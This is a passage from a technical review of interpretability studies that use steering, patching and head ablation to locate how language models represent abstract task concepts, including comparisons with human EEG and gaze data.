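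Steering is also weak evidence about where a model stores information. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, revisited a study that used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 heads to edit so that its answers would be more truthful. With a simple edit, the chosen heads worked much better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often did as well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were as effective as fine-tuning the whole model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. Opiełka and colleagues had less freedom, since they added the heads' own average outputs instead of training an edit. Adding the average outputs of random heads, scaled to the same length, would show how much the choice of heads matters.

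A vector can also raise accuracy without making the model perform the intended task. A forum post, *The Imposters Among Us*, describes function vectors for moving a month forward by a fixed number of months, such as from March to June. Some of them came from prompts whose examples used only September to December. The worst set of these vectors raised average accuracy from 8% to 26%, but 95% of the steered answers were the month before or after the one in the query, whatever the intended shift. The average still rose because a neighbouring month is sometimes the right answer. The post tested one small model and one family of tasks, but it is easy to check a vector's wrong answers in other cases too, as Opiełka and colleagues did for "salty".

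### Function vectors in other models

The advantage of function vectors in the matching format may not extend to all models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tested function vectors on 11 word tasks, using prompts without examples, and compared each model's accuracy with the same model's accuracy when given five examples.

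| Share of five-example accuracy recovered | Default settings | Best settings for each model and task |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% of combinations | 76% of combinations |
| At least 90% | 20% of combinations | 52% of combinations |

The best layer, multiplier and number of heads varied between models and tasks. In one seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, about 10% of the total, and its effect kept growing up to 512. This is evidence that a few heads are not always enough to convey the task. Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural difference that generally explained the variation.

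Nadaf found equally large differences between models with steering vectors built from the whole residual stream. When the task was to name a word's category, steering reached 90.2% accuracy in base Gemma 2 9B but 8.5% in base Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy after steering correlated strongly with accuracy before it, so some of the variation reflects how well each model can already do the task. Da Silva and colleagues partly allow for this by comparing each model's accuracy under steering with its own accuracy on prompts that include examples.

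In a model where function vectors barely work, concept vectors could outperform them even in the matching format. Because the outcome depends so much on the settings, a failure to steer is poor evidence that the heads play no part in the task.

### Detection and execution, or a backup

Opiełka and colleagues propose two explanations for why a model has both kinds of head. Concept-vector heads might detect the relation and pass it to function-vector heads, which then carry out the task. Or they might belong to a backup circuit that does not interact with the function-vector heads.

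Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, describe a similar division between heads. In classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, some heads move the stream towards the set of possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", and others move it towards the right label within that set. The parallel with detection and execution is loose, because Yang and colleagues identify both kinds of head by their effect on answer words, not by whether they encode a relation across formats. They also find that the first kind of head makes effective steering vectors, whereas in the word-relation studies function-vector heads do this.

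The two explanations make different predictions.

| Experiment | Detection feeds execution | Independent backup |
|---|---|---|
| Remove concept-vector heads | Accuracy falls and the function-vector heads' outputs change | Little change |
| Remove both kinds of head | Little worse than removing function-vector heads alone | Much worse than the two separate losses added together |
| Put clean outputs of several concept-vector heads into a corrupted run | The answer partly returns, unless researchers hold the function-vector heads at their corrupted outputs | The answer partly returns even then, if the backup was active in the clean run |

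Detection also requires at least some concept-vector heads to be in earlier layers than the function-vector heads they inform, because heads in the same layer work in parallel. Opiełka and colleagues mention the similar depth of the two sets as support for a backup, but layer averages can be similar even if many concept-vector heads come slightly earlier.

They also cite the absence of concept-vector heads from the patching results, but this is weaker evidence for a backup than it seems, because patching from clean to corrupted runs normally finds redundant heads. The heads would escape detection only if several had to act together, or if they wrote so little while the main circuit was working that their stored outputs were too weak to help. The concept score cannot rule out weak outputs, because cosine similarity ignores length. Researchers could remove the function-vector heads and measure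 whether the concept-vector heads' outputs grow.

Neither explanation easily accounts for the weak results without examples. An independent circuit should be able to perform the task, and a detection signal should trigger execution. The detection explanation could still hold, because the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues identified attend mainly to the example answers. Without examples, a correct signal might reach those heads, but there would be no answers for them to attend to.

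*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) provides a test of the backup explanation for GPT-2 small's name task. It ranks heads by how much more their removal matters once the three main heads are gone. Removing heads one at a time ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. With the main heads removed first, this rose to 94%. The same procedure would also work for concept-vector heads, with the function-vector heads removed first.

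A change after removal would still need careful interpretation, because it might not come from a backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) finds that some apparent repair in the name task comes from heads that already oppose the main heads in ordinary runs. This opposition weakens when the main heads are removed, so performance falls less even though no backup circuit has taken over. A concept-vector head would count as a backup only if it pushed towards the right answer after the removal, rather than just pushing less against it.

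In a pattern-completion task, Pinier and colleagues found that removing concept-vector heads hurt performance more than removing random heads. This counts against the possibility that concept-vector heads are neither detectors nor backups and that later layers hardly respond to them at their normal strength.

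## Pattern completion in 17 models: removing heads ranked by effect, by concept and by brain resemblance

In September 2026, Pinier and colleagues reported that removing concept-vector heads hurt performance in an experiment on 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked every head in each model by its estimated effect on the answer, by how well its outputs group prompts by concept, and by how closely those outputs resemble human brain activity during the same task. They then removed increasing numbers of heads from the top of each ranking. The word-relation studies had only patched concept-vector heads one at a time or added their combined output at many times its normal strength. Removing the heads tests whether a model relies on them in normal operation.

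### Completing a pattern

Each prompt gives three solved sequences, then an unsolved one that follows the same pattern in different words. For example, the model should continue "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" with "risk", a pattern written as AAABAAA → B. The other seven patterns, whose last item the model must also supply, are ABABCDCD, ABBAABBA, ABBACDDC, ABBCABBC, ABCAABCA, ABCDDCBA and ABCDEEDC. In the multiple-choice version, each sequence comes with four words to choose from, and the model replies with the word rather than an option letter. The abstract pattern is the concept here, as "antonym" was in the word-relation studies.

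An answer counts as correct only if the right word is the model's most probable next token out of its whole vocabulary. On English multiple-choice prompts, accuracy averaged about 63% and ranged from 25.0% in the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B to 87.5% in the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 72B.

The brain data come from Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*. Their 25 participants completed the same patterns with icons in place of words, and were right 83% of the time on average. During the task, the researchers tracked participants' eyes and recorded EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp. Each time a participant's gaze settled on an icon in the sequence, the next 600 milliseconds of EEG became one sample. Averaging the samples across participants and across 17 electrodes at the front of the head gives one waveform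 per pattern. The eight waveforms form 28 pairs, and attention heads are compared with the differences within those pairs.

### Three scores for every head

The patching score is the average indirect effect (AIE), which Pinier and colleagues mostly estimated by attribution patching. They corrupted each prompt by randomly redrawing the first block of each sequence, such as the AAAB in AAABAAA, and randomising the example answers. This destroys the pattern but keeps the layout and the kind of words.

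The concept score comes from RSA, as before, on prompts that used English words, German words or symbols and were either open-ended or multiple-choice.

The brain score is also a form of RSA, with the EEG differences in place of the concept matrix. For each head, the researchers scaled its outputs to length 1 and averaged them within each pattern p to get v̄(p). They then calculated the distance between each pair of patterns:

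D(p, q) = 1 − v̄(p) · v̄(q)

The brain score is Spearman's ρ between these 28 distances and the 28 EEG differences.

A head can score high on one of these RSA measures and low on the other. If its outputs separate all eight patterns cleanly but patterns that produce similar brain activity lie far apart, its concept score would be high and its brain score low. A head whose outputs vary so much that the patterns overlap could still have a high brain score, because that score uses only the averages.

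Brain scores hardly correlated with patching scores in any model (mean ρ = .017, range −.017 to .077). Attribution patching gives only a noisy ranking of the full list of heads, but even if the noise had cut the correlation to 60% of its true size, the true mean would be only about .03.

The correlation between brain and concept scores averaged .10, and its sign depended on the model.

| Models | Correlation of brain score with concept score |
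|---|---|
| Llama | .10 to .33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | .27 |
| Qwen 2.5, base | .02 to .21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instruction-tuned | −.21 to −.04 |
| Phi-4 | −.05 |

Resemblance to this brain signal is therefore not a reliable substitute for encoding the pattern, even between two versions of the same Qwen model.

### Removing heads in ranked order

In each model, the researchers set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero at every token and measured accuracy on 200 multiple-choice prompts. They removed 1 head, then 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on until none were left, and repeated this with five random orders. The result of interest is

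loss beyond random = accuracy after random removal − accuracy after ranked removal

with the same number of heads removed in both cases.

Such experiments can easily zero the wrong values. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of an attention layer's output after the output matrix had mixed the heads. In GPT-2 small, the effects of zeroing these slices barely correlated with those of zeroing the heads themselves (r = 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. Pinier and colleagues avoid this error by zeroing each head before the mixing.

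In Llama 3.1 70B, removing the 125 heads with the highest patching scores, 2.4% of the total, reduced accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%. Removing the top 800 reduced it to zero. Removing heads in order of brain score affected accuracy about as much as removing them at random.

The table gives the peak of the average curve across all 17 models and the number of models in which ranked removal was worse than random removal on average over the first 30% of heads.

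| Ranking | Peak loss beyond random | Share of heads removed at the peak | Models worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 42.6 points | 12.5% | 17 of 17 |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% | 17 of 17 |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% | 15 of 17 |

The order of the rankings is clear, but the sizes of their effects are harder to compare. The loss beyond random can never exceed the accuracy left after random removal. That accuracy shrinks as more heads are removed, which limits the measurable effect of a ranking that does most of its damage late. A model that starts at 25% accuracy can also lose only 25 points. Huang found an extreme case in which GPT-2 small got 0% on simple arithmetic, so no removal could lower its accuracy, though the log-probability of the right answer could still change. Pinier and colleagues saved the data needed to measure log-probability, but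 their main curves show accuracy.

The peak locations are also approximate, because the researchers tested only some head counts and drew straight lines between the results. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, they tested 800 heads and then 1,250.

A model that had lost the pattern but still picked one of the four words at random would be right 25% of the time. Since accuracy fell to zero, the function-vector heads must also support something more basic, perhaps the ability to choose from the list at all. Some of the damage from concept-ranked removal could also come from losing this ability. Comparing only the probabilities of the four options would help to distinguish a model that chooses the wrong word from one that no longer chooses from the list.

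The choice of prompts, at least, did not favour the patching score. The researchers calculated that score on open-ended prompts and the brain score on multiple-choice ones, then tested both by removing heads while the models answered multiple-choice prompts. Removing the function-vector heads did the most damage, even though they had been selected on open-ended prompts. In the word-relation study, by contrast, patching into multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect.

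### Why concept-ranked heads matter in bulk

Opiełka and colleagues found no concept-vector head among the heads with the strongest causal effect on word relations, but here, removing heads in order of concept score did more damage than removing them at random in every model. A head's low rank in a patching experiment is therefore poor evidence that the model could do without a large group of such heads. But at the peak of the concept curve, the group is about a fifth of the model's heads, or roughly 1,000 in Llama 3.1 70B, whereas the concept-vector heads in the word-relation study were only the top five.

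The heads may matter only in combination. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that in GPT-2 small's name task, the right name normally leads the wrong one by 2.57 in logits, and removing the three main heads changes this lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the eleven separate removals added together. The AIE can also miss heads that work only in combination. If concept-ranked heads share work like this, removing a group of them should do more damage than the separate removals added together. Pinier and colleagues do not report that comparison.

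A less interesting possibility is that the concept ranking includes many function-vector heads once the sets are this large. Chance overlap cannot explain the result, because removing heads at random also removes some function-vector heads. Of the 125 heads whose removal severely impaired Llama 3.1 70B, a random fifth of the model's heads would include about 24. But the top-100 lists for word relations in the same model shared three times as many heads as expected by chance. At that rate, the first 1,000 heads by concept score would include about 73 of the 125, which could account for much of the damage. Pinier and colleagues describe counting the heads shared by the two rankings but don't report the number.

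Yin and Steinhardt had this problem with induction heads. As they removed more heads, the damage from removing induction heads came closer to the damage from removing function-vector heads. They therefore left the top heads on the other ranking in place, and the same test would work here. If removing heads by concept score still did more damage than removing random heads when the top function-vector heads were left in place, shared heads could not fully explain the effect.

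The two experiments also intervened at different tokens. Patching replaced a head's output only at the last token, while removal silenced the head at every token, including those in the example sequences.

The change of task also matters. In pattern completion, the missing word usually appears earlier in the sequence, and the pattern determines which word to copy. The multiple-choice word relations often allowed a shortcut, so the model may need the concept less for them. Removing concept-vector heads on word relations or reporting their AIE on patterns would test this.

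Zeroing can also do damage simply by putting the model in an unnatural state, especially when it removes heads with long output vectors. A high concept score does not imply a long output vector, but the top-ranked heads could still have longer ones than average. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by replacing each head's output with its average over many prompts.

Layer position is the most serious rival explanation. In Llama 3.1 70B, the 150 heads with the highest concept scores all lie in layers 22 to 39 of 80, whereas the random orders draw from all 80 layers. If removing heads from the middle layers generally does more damage, any ranking that favours those layers will look causal.

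### Repetition heads and novelty heads

The best evidence on layers comes from a follow-up experiment on two kinds of attention. Pinier and colleagues took the 20 heads with the highest brain scores in Llama 3.1 70B and grouped them by where they attend in the sequence. Seven attended more to repeated symbols, such as the second A in AAABAAA, and nine to the symbol that occurs only once, such as the B. The other four resembled both groups. The researchers call the first two groups repetition heads and novelty heads, and used each group's average attention as a template to find similar heads in every model.

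Novelty heads and repetition heads both also occur among heads that are not brain-like. Across the 17 models, novelty heads make up 44.4% of the top 20 by brain score and 46.7% of all heads. Repetition heads are slightly more common in the top 20 than elsewhere, at 22.6% against 17.5%.

Removing heads in order of similarity to the repetition template lowered accuracy by up to 11.2 points more than random removal. With the novelty template, accuracy was never more than 0.3 points below that of random removal, and it was 14 points higher after 30% of heads were removed. In Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy was 63.5% after removing the 800 heads most similar to the novelty template, while the median after removing 800 random heads was below 50%. The researchers also tested novelty-ranked removal on eight tasks, including few-shot learning, retrieval and pattern completion. It did less damage than the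 random median on seven tasks and fell within the random range on the eighth, which was ordinary prose.

One reason may be that many novelty heads do very little. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 14 models and found that they could zero more than 12% of heads, chosen separately for each input, without changing accuracy on a broad test of knowledge by more than one percentage point. In most models, the length of a head's output vector was the best guide to whether the head was idle, and attention weights alone were less reliable.

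The novelty template reflects only how a head divides its attention among the seven symbols. A head that gives those symbols 1% of its total attention can match the template as well as one that gives them 90%. If the novelty ranking contains more heads with little output than a random sample does, removing them will do less damage. Comparing the lengths of the novelty heads' output vectors with those of other heads would show whether it does.

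But the follow-up experiment shows that many novelty heads have a clear effect on the model's output. In Llama 3.1 70B, Pinier and colleagues removed the 130 heads most similar to the repetition template, which lie in layers 16 to 35. For comparison, they removed 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers, and also five small random sets that contained neither kind of head and were spread over the layers in the same proportions. They put 25 heads in each random set so that removing one set would reduce the right answer's log-probability by about as much as removing the repetition heads did.

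| Heads removed | Number | Loss of accuracy | Change in concept representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition heads | 130 | 5.5 points | +0.026 |
| Novelty heads from similar layers | 130 | 15 points | −0.060 |
| Random heads of neither kind | 25 | 3.8 points on average | −0.017 on average |

Removing the 130 novelty heads caused a drop of 15 points, while removing the first 800 heads in the whole-model novelty ranking had caused a drop of only 8. The small effect of removing heads in that order must therefore depend partly on which layers the top-ranked heads come from. When heads are chosen from the whole model, removing repetition heads does more harm than removing random ones. But removing 25 random heads from the same layers as the repetition heads did nearly as much harm as removing 130 repetition heads, so in this model repetition heads may matter less than other heads in those layers.

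The layer matching was imperfect because 103 of the novelty heads had to come from a nearby layer, typically three away. The random sets excluded both kinds of head, so they may not represent their layers well. Even so, the reversal is large enough to cast doubt on every comparison with random heads from the whole model, including the one for concept-ranked heads. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that their main curves need controls matched by layer.

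Such controls do not always remove the effect. Huang picked the five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the correct word in a copying task. Four were in the first two layers. On new prompts, removing one of the five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers.

Finding matched controls is harder for a fifth of a model's heads than for five heads. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of reasoning models, used matched controls for sets of up to 512 heads. In some late layers, more than half of the heads were selected, so the control set had to include some of the selected heads.

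### Losing accuracy while keeping the concept

The last column of the table addresses a separate question, whether repetition heads build the concept representation. Two observations suggested that they might. Across the heads of Llama 3.1 70B, similarity to the repetition template correlated with the concept score (ρ = .45), and the repetition heads lay in slightly earlier layers than the heads with the highest concept scores.

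Pinier and colleagues removed the 130 repetition heads and examined 73 concept-vector heads in layers 34 and above, which come after most of the removed heads. For each of the 73, they measured the distances between its outputs on different multiple-choice prompts, measured the corresponding distances for open-ended prompts, and correlated the two sets. After the removal, the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.401 to 0.427. A classifier trained to name the pattern from these heads' outputs in the intact model was still right on 100% of prompts. Accuracy on the task fell from 70.5% to 65.0%.

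These heads contribute to the answer, but the measured encoding of the concept remains when they are removed, which is the reverse of the separation in the word-relation study. The result also shows why a correlation between two head scores is weak evidence that one kind of head feeds the other, even when the order of layers is plausible.

The effect on accuracy is small, at a net 11 answers out of 200, and removing individual random sets of heads lowered accuracy by between 0 and 8.5 points. The classifier's perfect score is weak evidence about damage to the representation, because it also scored 100% after the removal of novelty heads, which lowered accuracy by 15 points. The classifier has more information than it needs, so a partial loss would not lower its score. The correlation between formats is a more sensitive measure, since it fell when the researchers removed novelty heads. Other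 heads could also have replaced whatever the repetition heads normally supply.

The classifier is more informative about the intact model, which answered 29.5% of the prompts wrongly even though its concept-vector heads identified the pattern every time. The errors probably came from a later step, such as working out which symbol completes the pattern or choosing it from the list.

### Resembling people

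Novelty heads' attention follows the way human gaze changes from one pattern to another, but not where people look overall. Pinier and colleagues compared each pattern's average attention with the time that participants spent looking at each icon, after subtracting the average for each position. For the top 1% of novelty heads, the correlation was positive in all 17 models, with a mean of .373. For repetition heads, it was negative in all 17, with a mean of −.285. Without the subtraction, both correlations were slightly below zero.

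In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that appears only once is also the answer. The correlation for novelty heads averaged .47 on those five patterns and .12 on the other three. People may look at the odd one out because it is unusual or because they have worked out that it is the answer, and the results on these patterns fit both explanations. Function-vector heads also attend to that symbol, so attention to the answer does not show whether a head helps produce it.

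The brain score is less well supported than the gaze data because it relies on only 28 pairs, so some heads will score well by chance. If the pairs were independent, a head unrelated to the brain signal would have about a 0.3% chance of scoring above .5, and a model with 5,120 such heads would have about 17 above that threshold. The true number may be higher because each pattern appears in seven of the pairs. Some of the 20 heads from which the researchers derived the two templates could therefore have scored well by chance.

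The EEG target also varies considerably between people. In the original EEG study, Pinier and colleagues compared each participant's frontal signal with the average of all the others, and the mean correlation was only .24. The signal was related to how long people looked at the icons (r = .22), and the patterns differ in visual complexity, so the target may partly reflect how people inspect the sequence. Still, it contains more than noise, because at the level of whole layers the model distances correlated with the EEG distances at .61 on average, and only 1% of all possible relabellings of the patterns gave a match as good. The near-zero correlation with causal effect applies to this one signal, and a different brain measurement might pick out other heads.

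Selecting units with a method borrowed from brain imaging has given similarly poor results. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for units that respond more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, a contrast neuroscientists use to find brain regions involved in understanding other minds. They selected a second set by contrasting hard and easy arithmetic. In 11 language models and 5 that also process images, removing the top 1% of units did not hurt performance on the corresponding tasks more than removing random units. Removing units selected with arithmetic hurt performance on false-belief tasks more than removing those selected with false-belief stories. The study used no brain recordings, so it tests the selection method and not resemblance to the brain.

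A model's resemblance to people can depend on particular heads when the comparison is with people's mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) used everyday problems in which irrelevant details easily mislead both people and models, such as where a painting is after someone turns around. It used patching to find heads that respond to the relation, such as "north of", and others that respond to the irrelevant object. In Gemma 4 12B, zeroing the object-sensitive heads quickly reduced the match between the model's accuracy and people's. Zeroing the relation-sensitive heads reduced it less than zeroing random heads did. But the object-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, so this comparison needs the same control for layer as the pattern-completion study.

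*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) seems to conflict with this finding. It trained models to predict brain activity poorly and found that their language performance suffered. Pinier and colleagues think the two results need not conflict, because such training changes representations throughout the model. It could damage function-vector heads even if the heads that originally most resembled the brain did not produce the answers.

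## Studies in which causal and representational evidence agree

In some studies, the heads that change the answer do encode an abstract variable. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found such heads in Llama 3 70B with a simpler pattern task than the one Pinier and colleagues used. Each prompt contains two complete rows of random tokens and a third row that lacks its last item, as in "cup tree cup, dog pen dog, hat sun". The rows follow either the pattern ABA, as in this example, where the answer is "hat", or ABB. The model was right 95% of the time. Because the words are random, it could not have relied on associations between them, as it could in many of the multiple-choice word relations.

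### Separating a word from its role

Patching detects only what differs between two prompts, so Yang and colleagues built one kind of prompt pair that changes a word's role in the pattern and another that changes the word itself.

| What differs | Prompt that receives the patch | Prompt that supplies it | Answer if the head carries what differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | cup tree cup, dog pen dog, hat sun → hat | tree cup cup, pen dog dog, sun hat → hat | sun |
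| Word | cup tree cup, dog pen dog, hat sun → hat | cup tree cup, dog pen dog, sun hat → sun | sun |

In the role pair, "hat" is the right answer to both prompts, but it repeats the first word of the unfinished row in one and the second word in the other. Patching a head that carries only the word "hat" changes nothing, but patching one that carries the role, here "repeat the second word", makes the model favour "sun". Neither prompt has "sun" as its answer, so the head cannot simply have copied the other prompt's answer.

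In the word pair, both prompts follow the pattern ABA and only the last two words swap places. As a result, a head that carries the role has no effect, while a head that carries the word makes "sun" more likely.

The score for each head is the change in the logit difference between the two words:

s = (f\*[sun] − f\*[hat]) − (f[sun] − f[hat])

Here f gives the logits in the ordinary run and f\* gives them in the patched run. If "hat" leads by 3 before the patch and by 1 after it, the score is 2.

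By patching at different positions, Yang and colleagues found three types of head, with little overlap between them.

| Type of head | Pair that reveals it | Position of the patch | Layers | Where the head attends from there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Role | Third word of each complete row | Early | The earlier word that the third word repeats |
| Symbolic induction | Role | End of the prompt | Intermediate | The third words of the complete rows |
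| Retrieval | Word | End of the prompt | Late | The word to repeat in the unfinished row |

On this account, a symbol abstraction head finds the earlier word that matches the third one and outputs that word's position in the row as its role, mostly leaving out the word itself. Symbolic induction heads use the roles in the complete rows to predict the role of the missing word. Retrieval heads then find the word with that role in the unfinished row and copy it. In these prompts, a role always coincides with a position, so the experiment cannot distinguish an abstract variable A from "the first word in the row".

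### From effects to encoding

Yang and colleagues then applied RSA to the ten highest-scoring heads of each type. They used 40 sets of words and made four versions of each, one for every combination of the answer's two possible roles and two possible words. One hypothesis predicted similar outputs whenever the answer had the same role, and the other predicted them whenever the answer was the same word.

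The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads grouped mainly by role, and those of the retrieval heads grouped by word. The first two types also produced somewhat more similar outputs when the word was the same, so the match was not perfect. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the model as approximating symbolic processing. They suggest that the remaining information about words might help explain why a problem's content affects how well language models reason about it.

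They also removed heads in order of patching score, using new prompts. For each type, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. As a control, for each of these heads they instead removed the lowest-scoring head in the same layer, and they had to remove almost all the heads to do the same damage. This control rules out layer position alone as the explanation, which Pinier and colleagues could not do in their main experiment. Random heads from the same layers would have been a stricter control, since some of the lowest-scoring heads may work against the right answer.

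### Abstract in one format

The symbolic induction heads appear to be largely the same heads that produce function vectors. Yang and colleagues calculated every head's average indirect effect (AIE) on the same task, and it correlated with the symbolic induction score at r = .82. AIE's correlation with the usual measure of ordinary induction heads was only .13. A few heads with large effects can dominate such a correlation, so .82 is better evidence about those heads than about the rest.

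Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* provides further causal evidence for the link. She traced the three stages in three model families and found that function vectors could largely replace the induction stage. Adding scaled function vectors to prompts without examples raised accuracy to as much as 86%.

Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors are specific to a format. This need not conflict with the idea that function-vector heads encode an abstract role, because the two studies tested abstraction differently. Yang and colleagues changed the words of the prompt but kept its layout, so they counted an output as abstract if it stayed the same when the words changed. Opiełka and colleagues asked whether it also stays the same when an open-ended question becomes a multiple-choice one.

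A head can pass one test and fail the other. Let r be +1 when the answer repeats the first word and −1 when it repeats the second. Suppose a head outputs (r, 0) when the prompt consists of rows and (0, r) when it is a multiple-choice question. Within each format, the head's output depends only on r and not on the particular words, but outputs from different formats are always at right angles.

The function vectors for word relations were also similar within a type of format but not between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) likewise notes that an intervention can work, and work again on new data, without being invariant. Researchers could test the symbolic induction heads directly by also presenting the ABA and ABB problems as multiple-choice questions and checking whether the outputs still group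 by role across both formats.

### Out-of-date beliefs, photographs and lists

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland went further in changing the content of their prompts, adapting the patching method of Yang and colleagues to stories and computer programs. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 heads.

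In one version of the first task, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane, and the model has to say where Alice would go to find it. In another version, Alice sees the move, so her belief is up to date. The second task replaces Alice with a photograph taken before or after the move. The third uses Python lists. "b = a.copy()" creates a separate list that keeps its old values when the original changes, while "b = a" only gives the same list a second name, so the change shows up under both names. Sahin and colleagues use "divergence" for a belief, photograph or list that no longer matches the current state.

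They varied divergence and the answer separately. The table lists three sources for a patch into a prompt where Alice misses the move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, so the right answer is "Elm Avenue".

| What differs | Prompt that supplies the head's output | Its right answer | Answer if the head carries what differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Alice sees the truck move from Juniper to Elm | Elm | Juniper |
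| Answer | Alice misses the move from Juniper to Elm | Juniper | Juniper |
| Both | Alice sees the truck move from Elm to Juniper | Juniper | Juniper |

The divergence pair works like the role pair in the pattern task, because "Juniper" is not the right answer to either prompt.

Divergence had its strongest effects in heads in layers 29 to 35, and the answer had its strongest effects in layers 36 to 46. Across all heads, the two sets of scores correlated at only r = .21. Their sum predicted the scores for pairs that differed in both respects almost perfectly (r = .98), better than either set alone (.81 and .72). The divergence scores also correlated between tasks, at .76 to .87, so largely the same heads were involved in the tasks about beliefs, photographs and Python lists.

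Sahin and colleagues used 144 Python programs for RSA because, in the stories, divergence almost always goes together with the position of the answer in the text. The table gives the rank correlations for heads they had chosen by patching.

| Heads | Copy or alias | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 divergence heads, chosen on code | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| 14 answer heads, chosen on code | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 32 divergence heads, chosen on belief stories | 0.78 | 0.15 |
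| 22 answer heads, chosen on belief stories | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The values 0.85 and 0.46 are hard to compare directly because the two matrices have different ceilings. Half the programs use a copy, so the ceiling for the copy/alias matrix is about 0.87, and 0.85 is nearly perfect. The ceiling for the answer matrix is lower because fewer pairs share an answer. It would be about 0.5 if ten answers were equally common. For the same reason, the last row does not show that those heads encode divergence more strongly than the answer.

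Sahin and colleagues chose the heads in the third row for their effect on stories about people, but the heads also separated copies from aliases in programs with no people in them.

The fit was much weaker on a second, harder set of 144 programs, each of which contained both a copy and an alias, with a question that could be about either. For the 12 code divergence heads, the correlation with divergence fell to 0.29, below the 0.41 correlation with the queried item's position in the original list. Part of the fall reflects noisier data, since the estimated limit on any correlation dropped from 0.99 to 0.59, but the heads' outputs clearly carry information about position too.

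A further patching experiment addressed this problem by keeping the answer at the same position in both prompts. The divergence heads kept roughly 90% or more of their usual effect. Their effect therefore does not depend on a difference in the answer's position, even though their outputs contain some positional information.

### Steering from one task to another

Sahin and colleagues also tested whether the divergence signal itself transfers between tasks. For each of 22 divergence heads, they averaged the difference between its outputs on diverged and up-to-date prompts in one task. They then added that direction to the head's output in another task, scaled to the size of the difference that normally occurs there. Opiełka and colleagues, by contrast, had steered with concept vectors at ten or more times their normal strength.

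On belief prompts, directions from photographs shifted the answer by 23.2 logits more than random directions of the same length. Directions from the belief prompts themselves shifted it by 20.9, and directions from code by 15.6. Transfer to the other tasks was less complete:

| Prompts | Source of the direction | Effect relative to the task's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Beliefs | 68% |
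| Photographs | Code | 23% |
| Code | Beliefs | 36% |
| Code | Photographs | 39% |

Shuffling the directions among the heads almost eliminated the effect. These heads therefore change the answer, and part of what they write about divergence is the same for English stories and Python programs. Yang and colleagues tested a narrower kind of invariance. But all three tasks ask for a short open answer, so the results do not show that the heads would behave the same way on multiple-choice questions.

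Later heads also respond to this information. When Sahin and colleagues added the divergence direction to the residual stream, 26 answer heads in later layers attended more to the truck's old location, and when they subtracted it, these heads attended more to the current one. They then kept the steering in place but restored these heads' original queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. This undid 21% of the effect on false-belief prompts and 58% on true-belief prompts, compared with 5% and 7% for other heads in the same layers.

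The signal therefore acts partly by directing the answer heads to a location. But even with four times the natural difference, the model switched to the other location on only 31% of true-belief prompts and 5% of false-belief prompts.

### Relational heads in models that process images

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2026) combines RSA and patching in models that take both images and text. The model receives two sample images with the same nonsense label. Both show three objects in the same pattern, such as small, large, small. The model must then choose which of two new images the label fits. One has the same pattern with new objects (the relational match), and the other reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern (the object match). Gemma 4 26B chose the relational match 99.7% of the time.

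RSA compared the residual stream at the ends of the four images. In the early layers of the 4- and 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models, the samples were closer to the object match than to the relational match. This order reversed about 45% of the way through the smaller model and 30% of the way through the larger one. It never reversed in the smallest Qwen3.5 model, which chose at chance. The matrices for the two hypotheses correlate at −0.5 across the six pairs of images, so a layer that fits one hypothesis better will tend to fit the other worse.

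In Gemma 4 26B, which has 30 layers, patching identified one head in layer 12 that favoured the object match and another in layer 28 that favoured the relational match. In all seven models that Minegishi and colleagues patched, the strongest relational head was in the second half of the network. This matches the order that RSA found, but the two methods agree only about depth. RSA scored whole layers at the image positions, while patching scored single heads at the end of the prompt, so the study does not show that the relational heads themselves group images by relation.

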